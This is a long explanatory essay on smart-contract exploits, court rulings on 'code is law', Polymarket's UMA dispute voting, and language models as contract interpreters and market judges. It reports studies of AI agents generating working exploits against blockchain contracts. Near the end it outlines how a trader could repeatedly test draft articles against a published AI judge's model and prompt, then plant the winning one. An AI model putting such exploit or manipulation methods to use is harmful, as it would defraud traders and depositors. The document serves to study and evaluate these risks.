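It is less clear whether the brothers broke an obligation to the bots' owners, and "ambiguity" may be the right word there. Ethereum takes part of the deposit of any validator that signs two conflicting blocks. The code specifies the deduction but not whether it is a fine for doing something forbidden or a fee for doing something allowed. A car park that automatically charges 20 euros for staying overnight creates the same doubt, which a sign in plain language would resolve. Opinions about the victims also differ, because the bots made their money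 at the expense of ordinary traders. Prosecutors charged both brothers, as they had charged Eisenberg.

### How well do AI agents find these flaws?

Finding such flaws used to take scarce expertise, and researchers have begun to measure how much of the work AI agents can do. These agents are language models that can run programs, see the results and try again. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (2025), Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou gave models tools for reading contracts and testing attacks on a copy of the blockchain. Their system produced working attacks on 17 of the 27 contracts (63%) in a standard set of past cases.

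Anthropic reported a larger test in December 2025, in *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*. It used 405 contracts that had been attacked since 2020, and ten models together exploited 207 of them in simulation. The contracts attacked after the models' training text was collected are better evidence of the models' ability, because the models could have read about the older attacks. The agents' exploits of those later contracts were worth up to US$4.6 million. The researchers also ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both found the same two new flaws, together worth US$3,694. Running one of the models cost US$3,476, or about US$1.22 per contract, slightly less than the flaws were worth.

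*EVMbench* (2026), by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, tested defence as well as attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in about 72% of the attack tasks, compared with about 32% for GPT-5, released roughly six months earlier. Agents did worse when they had to list all the serious flaws in a contract or repair flaws without breaking anything else. Companies have since released stronger models, so all these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

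An attack's success is easier to measure than an audit's, which may explain part of the difference. An agent that tries to take money can check whether its balance has grown and continue until it has. An agent that looks for flaws has no such signal, and some stopped after finding one, which is enough for a thief but not for a developer, who has to find them all.

Gervais and Zhou also calculated who would gain more from scanning contracts continuously. If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, attackers break even when a flaw is worth about US$6,000, but defenders only when it is worth about US$60,000, because a thief takes everything, while they assumed that an outsider who reports the flaw receives a tenth of it as a reward. Larger rewards would narrow the gap. The comparison does not apply to a contract's own developers, who protect the full amount and can run the same agents before putting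 the contract on the blockchain. People with money in old contracts that nobody can change are worse off. A defender who finds a flaw there cannot repair it and can only tell them to withdraw, or take the money first and promise to return it, as the volunteers did with The DAO.

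## Do courts accept that whatever the code permits is allowed?

Prosecutors in New York have tried the people behind three of these exploits. In May 2025 a judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud over Mango Markets. In October 2026 a jury convicted Jonathan Spalletta of computer fraud for draining Uranium Finance, and the next month a different judge acquitted the Peraire-Bueno brothers. Neither judge adopted the principle that "code is law", though some of its supporters count the acquittals as victories. The courts asked whether anyone had made a false statement or lacked permission and, in civil cases, what the parties had agreed.

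### Did Eisenberg lie to anyone?

Wire fraud is the federal crime of using electronic communications to obtain money or property through false statements or promises. The falsehood has to be material, which roughly means that it could have influenced the decision to hand over the money. At Eisenberg's trial in 2024, prosecutors argued that he had made a false statement by pressing a button marked "borrow", because this implied that he would repay the loan and that his collateral was valuable. The jury convicted him of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation.

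Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the wire fraud conviction, which an American judge can do if the evidence was too weak for any reasonable jury to convict. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the judge's reasons. Mango had no terms of service, and prosecutors had not shown that it required users to promise repayment or that "borrow" carried any obligation on the platform, whatever the word usually means. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" Subramanian wrote, and the button could equally have read "access collateral". He also rejected the argument about the collateral, because Mango's program measured its value automatically and Eisenberg had made no false statement.

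A pawnshop works in a similar way. A customer who leaves a watch and takes 100 euros does not promise to come back, because the shop can sell the watch if he doesn't. If he says a plated watch is gold, he has lied. But suppose he spends the morning buying identical watches at other shops for absurdly high prices, then pawns his own without making any claim about it, and the pawnbroker looks up the latest sale price to value it. He has cheated in some sense, but he has told the pawnbroker nothing false. The natural complaint is that he rigged the market, which is a separate offence.

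Prosecutors had also charged Eisenberg with price manipulation. Subramanian found the evidence of it sufficient, but he vacated both commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and too little of his conduct was connected to the New York district where he was tried. Such a ruling normally leaves prosecutors free to try again elsewhere, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department had to decide whether to do so. This part of the decision is hard to reconcile with code as law, because the judge thought a jury could convict Eisenberg for the way he had raised the price of MNGO even though Mango's program accepted that price.

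Finding a false statement is also difficult in cases that don't involve blockchains. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that prosecutors have trouble with manipulation that consists only of trading, and often argue that the trades themselves implied something false.

### What does "borrow" mean?

The government appealed the wire fraud acquittal. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, it argued that the plain meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. It also relied on Mango's user guide, which stated that borrowers must pay interest and "maintain a Health Ratio above 0%" until they repaid the loan. This ratio measures how far a user's collateral exceeds their debts.

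For most speakers, repayment is part of the core of "borrow", in Hart's sense. Someone who takes a neighbour's ladder and means to keep it has not borrowed it. But the word may mean less on a platform where lenders never learn the borrower's name and rely entirely on collateral. The user guide is also ambiguous. "Must maintain" could state a duty, or it could describe how the program works, which sells the collateral of users whose ratio falls too low. A phone manual may state that the owner must keep the battery charged, but an owner who lets it run down has not broken a promise. Prosecutors may be turning a description in the user guide into a norm, as blockchain advocates did with Lessig's description of software.

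The government also argued that fraud does not require a written contract, and that Mango's program was no different from the software banks use to approve loans. It added that people controlled the program and could pause or change it, as they did after the exploit. These arguments weaken any claim that a blockchain program deserves special treatment. They do less to show that Eisenberg made a false statement, because a bank usually asks applicants to state their income, and Mango did not ask Eisenberg for any such information.

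The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, had apparently not ruled on the appeal by late November 2026. *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), published by the law firm Steptoe on 26 November, still treats Subramanian's decision as good authority. If the prosecutors win the appeal, the court can restore the jury's wire fraud verdict without a new trial.

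### Did a signature promise a valid block?

The trial of the Peraire-Bueno brothers ended in November 2025 when the jury could not agree on a verdict. DL News reported that Judge Jessica Clarke had told the jurors that "wrongful means a bad purpose" and that the brothers did not have to know their actions were illegal. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users, told the news site The Block that he would have been "incredibly confused" as a juror without a background in the field. But jurors who understood the scheme could also have disagreed about whether it was fraud.

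A year later, on 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers because prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation. Prosecutors had alleged two, the first of which was the bait. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes a hearing at which they argued that the brothers deceived the bots by switching a purchase to a sale. Clarke agreed with the defence that the bait was not a promise about the order of the trades in a block. A trade waiting in Ethereum's public queue is not a promise that it will appear in a particular block, and the bait trades did go through less than a minute later.

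The second alleged misrepresentation was the signed header with two fields set to zero, so Clarke had to consider what a validator's signature means. Prosecutors interpreted it as a promise to publish a valid block. Clarke found that they had not ruled out another interpretation, in which the validator commits either to propose the block or to pay a penalty. The brothers paid a penalty of about 1 ether, then worth less than US$2,000, and gained about US$25 million. Like the car park's overnight charge, this penalty could be a fee rather than a fine, and a criminal defendant gets the benefit of that doubt.

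The relay also never checked the two false fields, so Clarke concluded that they had not affected what it did, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case*. This follows from the requirement that a falsehood be material, but it has the odd result that fraud is harder to prove when a program checks less. Prosecutors would have had a stronger case if the relay had checked the fields and a forgery had got past it.

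Clarke contrasted the scheme with spoofing, in which a trader places orders that they intend to cancel, to make demand or supply look larger than it is. Regulated markets prohibit spoofing, so other traders can take an order as a sign that someone really wants to trade. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The evidence at trial covered how the software worked but included no rules of conduct that bound the brothers.

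She accepted that they may have frustrated the "spirit" of the relay's design, but held that doing so is not in itself fraud. Fuller would probably have objected, because the relay's purpose was obvious. Still, the argument for following the letter of the law is strongest in criminal law, where people need fair warning, as the Supreme Court held in McBoyle's case. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry group, argued similarly in a brief in the brothers' case, objecting that the government wanted to impose "novel and retroactive rules" without claiming that the brothers had broken any existing rule for software developers.

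In a statement quoted by the crypto news site Protos, Clarke said the ruling does not decide whether the brothers' behaviour was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". The acquittal is final, since the US Supreme Court held in 1977 that the government cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a hung jury. Clarke relied on Subramanian's decision, so a government victory in the Eisenberg appeal would undermine her reasoning, but the brothers would remain acquitted.

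### Why did a jury convict Spalletta?

Spalletta exploited Uranium twice in April 2021, according to the prosecutors' account published by Townhall, an American news and opinion site. On 8 April he repeatedly withdrew more in rewards than he was entitled to and took about US$1.4 million. He then pressed Uranium into letting him keep about US$386,000 as a "bug bounty", a reward for reporting a flaw, in exchange for returning the rest. Prosecutors called the bounty a sham. On 28 April he used the exchange's arithmetic error to take about US$53.3 million. The jury convicted him of computer fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison, and money laundering, which carries up to 20.

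| | Eisenberg | Peraire-Bueno brothers | Spalletta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main charges | Wire fraud, commodities fraud and manipulation | Wire fraud | Computer fraud |
| Weakness in the program | It valued collateral at a price he could move | The relay accepted an invalid header | One side of a comparison used the wrong scale |
| Terms of use | None, according to the judge | None, according to the judge | Not the stated basis of the charge |
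| Jury | Convicted | Could not agree | Convicted |
| Judge's decision after the trial | Acquitted him of wire fraud, vacated the other convictions | Acquitted them | No reported decision to overturn the verdict |

The different charge probably explains much of the different result. Offences under the federal computer fraud statute mostly depend on whether the defendant was authorised to use the computer or to cause the damage. Prosecutors described Spalletta's transactions as deceptive, but they did not have to base their case on a broken promise. If they had charged him with wire fraud, he could have argued, much as Eisenberg did, that Uranium's program calculated the withdrawals and that he had made no false statements.

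Other differences also matter. Uranium's flaw was plainly a bug, whereas Mango's program valued collateral as its developers had planned. Spalletta had written to someone, "I did a crypto heist", and explained that he had exploited a bug, while Eisenberg publicly called his trades legal. Juries also don't give reasons for their verdicts. None of the three juries acquitted anyone, and Eisenberg's convicted him before a judge found the evidence insufficient.

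An exploiter charged with computer fraud can also use a version of "code is law" as a defence. Anyone may send instructions to a public smart contract, so he can claim that he had permission for whatever the program accepted. The US Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* gives this argument some support. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that part of the computer, whatever his purpose.

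An older Australian case, *Kennison v Daire* (1986), supports the prosecution's side. Kennison had closed his bank account but kept his card, and used it to withdraw A$200 from a cash machine that, when offline, was programmed to pay anyone with a card and the right code without checking for an account. The High Court upheld his conviction for larceny, a form of theft. It held that the bank had not consented to the withdrawal just by having a machine that allowed it.

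This reasoning fits Uranium well, since no exchange would agree to give away nearly everything in its pools for a few coins. It fits Mango less well. Mango intended to lend against MNGO at the market price, so a court would first have to decide whether that consent covered a price the borrower had just pushed up.

French prosecutors brought a charge of unauthorised access in the Platypus case and lost. In February 2023 a young man took cryptocurrency worth about US$8.5 million from Platypus, a service on the Avalanche blockchain. Its emergency withdrawal function let him take back his collateral without repaying what he had borrowed against it. Much of the money then became stuck in his own program, and he told the court he had planned to return the funds for a reward. In December 2023 a Paris criminal court acquitted him and his brother. It found no fraudulent access, because the smart contract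 was open to anyone, and none of the deceptive manoeuvres that French law requires for fraud.

The Platypus case therefore makes it harder to explain the American results by the charge alone. Its flaw resembled Uranium's more than Mango's, and the charges included the kind that succeeded against Spalletta. But the acquittal went to appeal, and a French trial court's decision does not bind other judges, so the acquittal is weak evidence of what French law requires.

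### Do the acquittals make code law?

Suppose Mango had displayed one sentence above the button: "By borrowing, you promise to repay, and you confirm that you have not traded to move the price of your collateral." Eisenberg would have had to make a false statement to get the money, and Subramanian's main reason for acquitting him would have disappeared. The sentence would have changed the result without changing Mango's code, which could not happen if the code settled what people may do.

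Steptoe similarly concludes from Clarke's ruling that clearer exchange rules or binding terms might have brought the case closer to spoofing. Both judges found that prosecutors had failed to prove one element of one crime. Neither held that the defendants owned the money they took, and both left room for other charges.

Civil courts can decide ownership separately, under a lower standard of proof. After the exploit, Mango's token holders voted for a deal in which Eisenberg returned about US$67 million and kept about US$47 million, and they promised not to seek a criminal investigation. That promise did not bind prosecutors, and neither did Uranium's bounty in Spalletta's case. In 2023 Mango Labs sued Eisenberg for the rest of the money, arguing that he had obtained the deal through duress.

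The rulings give exploiters some practical protection where a system has no terms of use. A company that runs an exchange can require customers to accept its terms, but no company runs Ethereum, and anyone can run a validator without agreeing to terms. Some people in the field want to keep it that way. Van Valkenburgh feared that the prosecutors' theory of an "honest validator" would let the government "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators". Protecting validators from unwritten rules is reasonable, but it leaves their victims with only the checks that programmers put in the code.

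Adding terms would also bring back the need for interpretation, which smart contracts were supposed to avoid. Someone would have to decide what "trading to move the price" means, since every large purchase moves the price a little. A trader who bought MNGO because he liked it, and borrowed against it a week later, might or might not have broken the promise.

### Whose state of mind counts when two programs trade?

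Contract law comes closer to letting a program's result stand, because people can agree to be bound by that result. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. It concerned an ordinary cryptocurrency exchange rather than a smart contract on a blockchain, but programs on both sides made the trades.

In April 2017 a fault cut Quoine's exchange off from outside market prices, and most of the offers on it disappeared. Quoine's program calculated that some customers with loans no longer had enough collateral and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available. The only offers left came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times their market value. Quoine cancelled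 the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Under Quoine's terms, a completed order was irreversible. To escape them, Quoine relied on the law of mistake, under which a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. Because the trading programs had no knowledge of their own, the court considered what the person who wrote B2C2's program knew or believed when he wrote it, and whether he learned anything relevant before the trades took place. He had set the fallback price partly to protect B2C2 when data was missing, and he had not expected anyone to trade at it by mistake. The majority held that Quoine had broken the contract.

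One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He thought the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach prevents a firm from benefiting from its program's inability to notice an absurd price. But it also leaves traders less certain that a completed trade will stand, and Quoine had promised them that it would.

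B2C2 won, but the majority's approach would often work against someone who deliberately exploits a bug. A programmer who discovers Uranium's error and writes a program to exploit it knows that the exchange is making a mistake. The case also dealt only with programs that always give the same output for the same input. The trial judge noted that the law might have to develop differently for systems with something like a mind of their own. If a language model chose the price, a court could learn little about the trade from what the model's developer believed during training.

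The trial judge had also refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin, whose price had since risen greatly, and left B2C2 to claim damages. A smart contract could have transferred the coins, but it could not have considered whether money would be a fairer remedy.

### Can code mean something other than what it does?

In 2021 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, advised the government that existing contract law could deal with smart contracts without new legislation. When a binding contract has terms written in code, it proposed that courts ask what the code would mean to a reasonable person with knowledge and understanding of code. Judges could rely on expert programmers for this, as they rely on translators when a contract is in a foreign language.

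Under this test, a term in code can mean something different from what the program did. A competent programmer who saw the mismatched scales in Uranium's code would probably conclude that one of the numbers was wrong. A court could then hold that customers were entitled only to what the correct formula would have paid, even though the program paid out far more.

The test is less useful for Mango, because a competent programmer would conclude that the code was meant to use the market price, and it did. The test is also a problem for people who cannot read code, since an expert's reading would decide what they had agreed to. English consumer law gives them some separate protection, because a business must make its written terms transparent and cannot rely on unfair ones.

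The Commission encouraged parties to state in ordinary language how the code relates to any written terms, which takes priority, and who bears the loss if the program malfunctions. A clause like The DAO's, under which the code prevails, could therefore be effective in England between businesses that understood it, because contract law enforces their agreement. A judge could still refuse to apply the clause in favour of someone who had obtained that agreement by fraud.

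## Who decides when a smart contract turns on a disputed word?

Garrick Wilhelm bet US$567 on Polymarket that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government, and some traders argued that this counted as a deal with Hezbollah. Wilhelm read the rules and disagreed, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. The smart contract could pay out once it had an answer, but its code could not determine whether a truce with the Lebanese government counted as a truce with Hezbollah.

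Some bets avoid this problem. To settle a bet on whether bitcoin's price will rise within an hour, Polymarket takes the starting and ending prices from Chainlink, a network that supplies market data to blockchains, and a program compares them. That leaves nothing to interpret, although a correct price can still mislead, as it did at Mango Markets. Truces have no such data feed, so Polymarket relies on the UMA oracle for most other questions.

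### From a proposal to a payout

Polymarket describes the procedure in its user documentation:

1. Once the outcome seems known, anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically US$750.
2. For the next two hours, anyone who disagrees can dispute the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A first dispute cancels the proposal and starts a new round, with a new proposal and another two-hour window.
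4. A second dispute sends the question to the people who hold UMA's tokens. They debate it for 24 to 48 hours on Discord, a chat service, and then vote for about two days. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens that the voter has staked, or put down as a deposit.
5. The smart contract pays US$1 for every share in the winning answer and nothing for the others.

Whoever loses a dispute loses the bond, but half of it goes to UMA rather than to the winner. 0xkowloon's *Market Resolution*, an online guide to the code, explains that if the winner received everything, a dishonest proposer who feared exposure could dispute their own false answer from a second account and get all the money back.

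Only 0.2% of Polymarket contracts go to a vote, according to a company spokeswoman. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,323 past votes and found that voters had ruled the proposal premature in 54% of them. Voters need little interpretation to see that a "No" proposed on 20 June is too early if the event could still happen until 30 June.

Polymarket can publish "additional context" for a bet after trading has begun, as long as this does not change the "fundamental intent" of the question. Someone at the company therefore has to decide what that intent was, after people have already put money on both answers.

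### Why voters guess what other voters will say

Voters vote in secret, and those in the minority are penalized, according to DL News. UMA has no separate record of the truth to check the votes against, so it treats the majority's answer as correct when applying the penalty.

The system relies on what economists call a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. If the question is who won an election, the truth is the obvious choice, so voters will converge on it even if they cannot consult one another. The penalty for voting against the majority works less well when the truth is debatable. Suppose a voter thinks that a jacket is part of a suit, but also thinks there is an 80% chance that the majority will vote "No". If the penalty is US$100, voting "Yes" will cost her US$80 on average and voting "No" only US$20, so she has a financial reason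 to vote against her own opinion.

Now suppose she also owns 10,000 "No" shares, which will pay US$10,000 if "No" wins. The bet matters far more to her than the penalty, and if her side wins she pays no penalty. The rule deters people who try to manipulate a vote and fail, but not those who succeed. UMA's other defence is that a scandalous ruling should lower the price of its token and so hurt the large holders. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to what someone can gain from a particular bet and does not compensate the traders who lost.

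Controlling a vote takes 65% of the stake, and in 24 of about 3,000 disputed markets, the money bet was worth more than that much stake. This probably overstates the incentive to attack, since one attacker would rarely collect all the money in a market. Even so, buying the verdict in these markets could in principle have paid for itself.

Token holders can vote on their own bets. A Wall Street Journal analysis, carried by Mint, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters over a year to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. Such a voter may still vote honestly, but a judge with a bet on a case would have to step aside. Voting power is also concentrated. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how such markets work, found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and 13 controlled more than the 65% needed to win. A spokesman for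 the foundation behind UMA replied that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money.

### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

In May 2025 Polymarket opened a bet on the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, had worn military-style clothes in public since the Russian invasion, and in February a reporter had chided him for it at the White House. The bet would pay people who had chosen "Yes" if anyone photographed or filmed him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June and a consensus of credible reporting confirmed it.

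On 24 June, Volodymyr Zelensky attended a NATO summit in the Netherlands in what 404 Media described as a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. Both were black, and he wore no tie. According to a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the BBC, the New York Post and a well-known menswear commentator called the outfit a suit. The financial site Benzinga described the jacket as "military-style". Vuk Digital's *When 50+ News Outlets Say Yes, But the Market Says No* (2025), a page that campaigned for a "Yes" payout, counted more than 50 outlets that supported its position.

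An account under Polymarket's brand had called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit, but on 1 July the company announced that credible reporting had not confirmed that it was one. Polymarket also relabelled the account as "community run", according to Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*.

UMA's token holders voted on the question three times, with the results that Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records:

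| Dispute | Winning answer | Share of votes | Share for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | No suit yet | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | No suit yet | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | No suit | 93.25% | 5.44% |

The market closed on 8 July with a trading volume of US$242 million. Volume counts every trade, including repeated sales of the same share, so total losses were much smaller. The losing traders were furious, and one called the outcome "the biggest scam in Polymarket history" and accused large token holders of ignoring the press reports that the rules required them to follow. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation.

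The rule defined neither "suit" nor "consensus". A black jacket without a tie is a good example of what Hart called the penumbra of a word, and it was unclear whether a journalist who casually wrote "suit" in a headline had confirmed anything. If press reports were meant to settle the question, the voters' own opinions of the outfit were irrelevant and the "Yes" side had a strong case. "No" was easier to defend if the photographs were meant to settle it.

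Voters may have been following precedent, so the lopsided votes do not show that 93% of them thought Zelensky was not wearing a suit. In May they had considered a similar outfit, which he wore to a meeting in Rome, and ruled that it was not a suit, The Defiant reported. Anyone who expected the others to follow that ruling had a financial reason to follow it too, and by July two more results pointed the same way. Courts also follow precedent, but they explain why the earlier case resembles the new one. The ballot's "Unknown / 50-50" option, the closest thing to an admission that the rule did not settle the case, received 0.02% of the vote.

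### A minerals deal that nobody had signed

The suit was a borderline case, but UMA has also approved answers that look plainly wrong. In March 2025 a market with about US$7 million in trading let people bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Between 24 and 25 March the price of "Yes" rose from 9 cents to a full dollar, although CoinDesk (2025) reported that the two governments had reached no official agreement. Someone proposed "Yes", others challenged it, and the token holders confirmed it, so traders who had bought at 9 cents received about eleven times what they paid.

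Suspicion fell on BornTooLate.eth, an account with about 1.3 million UMA tokens and one of the five largest stakers. Polymarket called the episode "unprecedented", according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025), but refused refunds because it said this was not a "market failure". UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack. The trading records give them some support, because nobody seems to have made a large profit from the ruling (Boorghani's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*).

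The evidence that the answer was wrong is therefore much stronger than the evidence that there was a theft. Large holders may have misjudged the question, and smaller ones may have gone along with them. *SoK* suggests that people may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early. UMA's secret ballot should reduce this fear, but a large holder can still announce a position during the debate. Whichever explanation is right, traders who had correctly predicted that there would be no deal lost their money.

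Later disputes have involved larger sums. In June 2026, a US$345 million Polymarket market on peace with Iran stalled because an interim agreement might not count as the "permanent" peace that the rules required (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). A lawsuit the following month alleged that Polymarket's method of establishing the truth can be manipulated (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

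### Can a language model find the bad wording beforehand?

If unclear wording causes many of these disputes, the easiest remedy may be to fix the wording before anyone bets. In July 2026, Free Systems published a test of whether a language model could find the contracts that need fixing. The researchers collected 10,000 sets of rules from Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi. They had GPT-4.1 grade each set on ten possible flaws, such as a missing source or an unclear name, from 0 for no concern to 3 for severe ambiguity. They then used the grades in a statistical model to estimate the risk of a dispute. The main analysis covered Polymarket and left out disputes over premature proposals.

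Given one contract that led to a dispute and one that did not, the method ranked the disputed contract as riskier about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. The researchers also graded the contracts from A to CCC, and those graded CCC were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those graded A. The flaws that best predicted a dispute were a vague central question, doubt about which person or organisation counts, and the lack of a named source. Wilhelm's bet on Hezbollah had the second flaw.

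A contract with a high-risk grade can still be unlikely to lead to a dispute. If 1 in 1,000 A-grade contracts led to a dispute, and CCC contracts did so at 3.4 times that rate, more than 99% of CCC contracts would still be undisputed. The grades are more useful for choosing which rules to rewrite than for predicting whether a particular contract will be disputed.

The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4.1's training data may also have included accounts of some of the disputes, which may have led it to grade those contracts more harshly. They plan to repeat the test on contracts that are still open. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because an event that is hard to judge may also be hard to write rules for. In that case, better drafting would help less than one would expect from the figures.

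In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) got a much less encouraging result. They gave four language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes, and asked which ones would. The best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%. They concluded that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting news rather than from the text. The results may differ partly because the two teams counted different kinds of disputes. Wen and colleagues apparently included disputes over premature proposals, which depend on someone's haste and can't be detected in the rules. They also asked the models for a direct prediction, whereas Free Systems trained a separate model on detailed grades.

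Clearer wording can create other problems. One market on the end of a US government shutdown named a federal agency's website as its source. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the agency did not update the page until the next day, so people who had correctly bet on the 12th lost. The rule was clear, but hardly any bettors can have wanted the result to depend on when somebody edited a website. Another market relied on an online map of the war in Ukraine, and someone allegedly altered the map to change the result.

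### Juries and company staff

Kleros, a dispute service that has run on Ethereum since 2018, refers each case to a small, randomly drawn jury instead of all token holders. People stake tokens to enter the draw, and a larger stake gives them a better chance. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, while the others lose part of their stake. The losing party can pay for an appeal to a new jury with twice as many members plus one.

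Appeals protect well against an attacker who owns a minority of the tokens. If the attacker has 30% of the stake and all other jurors vote honestly, the chance of a corrupt majority is about 22% on a jury of three, 13% on a jury of seven and 5% on a jury of 15. But with 60% of the stake, the attacker's chance rises from about 65% on a jury of three to 79% on a jury of 15. Randomly selected jurors also still gain by guessing the majority's view, so a Kleros jury might well have ruled the same way on Zelensky's jacket as UMA's voters did.

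Kalshi's own staff make the decision. They check each outcome against a source named in advance, and a committee considers ambiguous cases. Traders have to trust a single company, but they know who decided, and a US regulator supervises the company. The main drawback is that staff have to check every market, while UMA needs people only when somebody objects.

Liu and colleagues propose a compromise in which token holders would still vote, but anyone could appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer would not reverse the payout, but could confiscate the stakes of those who voted for a wrong answer and use the money to compensate traders. This would work for the minerals market, but the researchers exclude ambiguous markets, such as the one about the suit, because a reviewer cannot fairly punish people for a wrong answer when the rules do not identify a right one.

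### Language models as judges

In a January 2026 article for a16z crypto, the political economist Andrew Hall proposed that a language model should decide instead. Whoever creates a bet would record the exact model and prompt on the blockchain before trading began, so that everyone could inspect them. Hall, who works with the research lab of the investment firm a16z, argues that a model doesn't place bets or take bribes. He accepts that it will make mistakes but thinks traders can allow for predictable ones.

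Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that language models are not designed to give the same answer twice. In their experiment, Wen and colleagues asked each model about every market three times. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of markets, but GPT-4o did so in only 64%. A record on the blockchain also does not keep a model running, and the company that offers the model may withdraw it before a bet is settled.

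Wen and colleagues mainly tested whether models with web search would reach the same rulings as UMA. The best model agreed with UMA in about 90% of 259 disputed markets. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a model that repeated a mistaken ruling would still have scored a point. The researchers also relied on an instruction in the prompt to stop the models from reading news published after the vote, and the score may be too high if the models read it anyway.

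Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested AI models on 1,189 Kalshi questions, treating the company's rulings as correct. Three models voting separately, with confident answers given more weight, were right 83.43% of the time, about one percentage point better than the best single model. The models often made the same mistakes, so adding more of them helped little. Accuracy was about 93% on sports but only 58% on questions about companies. These were small or older models, and current ones would probably do better.

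The models' disagreements were more useful than their combined answer. When all three agreed with high confidence, they were right on 97.87% of 563 questions, with about 12 errors. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. Kota suggests settling the first group automatically and sending the other 626 questions to people.

Debate reduced the models' accuracy to about 76%, because models often switched from a right answer to a wrong one that another model had stated confidently. This matters for a model that judges disputes using web sources, since traders can publish whatever they like online. Hall acknowledges that traders might plant news stories or even try to influence a model's training data. He considers both harder than bribing a voter but offers no experiment to support this.

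Publishing the model and prompt beforehand may make such attacks easier, because a trader can run the same model on draft articles about a black jacket until one produces the verdict he wants, then post that article where the model will search. A planted article could also fool a human voter, but the trader can't repeatedly test drafts on her first. Requiring several independent sources would make the attack harder, but the prompt would then have to specify what to do when honest sources disagree, as the BBC and Benzinga did about the jacket.

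## How well do language models interpret contracts and rules?

The tests of language models on prediction markets could show only whether the models repeated earlier rulings, not whether those rulings were right. Studies of how models read contracts, statutes and other rules have the same problem. Some check whether a model's answers match those of ordinary people, and others check whether a model gives the same answer when someone rephrases the question. Few can check whether an answer is correct, because lawyers often disagree on the correct answer.

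A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, and three gave the same answer every time. A model that always answers "covered", regardless of the facts, would be perfectly stable on such questions and would also agree with the majority of ordinary readers in 61% of these disputes.

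### Does the answer change with the wording?

In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed that courts use language models to help establish what contracts mean, and tried the idea on five disputes. The same year, Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about a contractor's insurance. He reasoned that models can predict how people normally use words because they learn from varied writing, from novels to "gossip rags and comment threads". Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that supporters also hope models will stop judges from choosing whichever dictionary suits them.

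Jonathan Choi tested how stable such answers are in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He had Claude 3.5, a model from 2024, write 2,000 paraphrases of each of Arbel and Hoffman's five disputes, and found that various models' answers depended heavily on the paraphrase. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since Claude sometimes changed the wording substantially. If a paraphrase replaces "flood" with "overflow", a careful reader might change her answer too.

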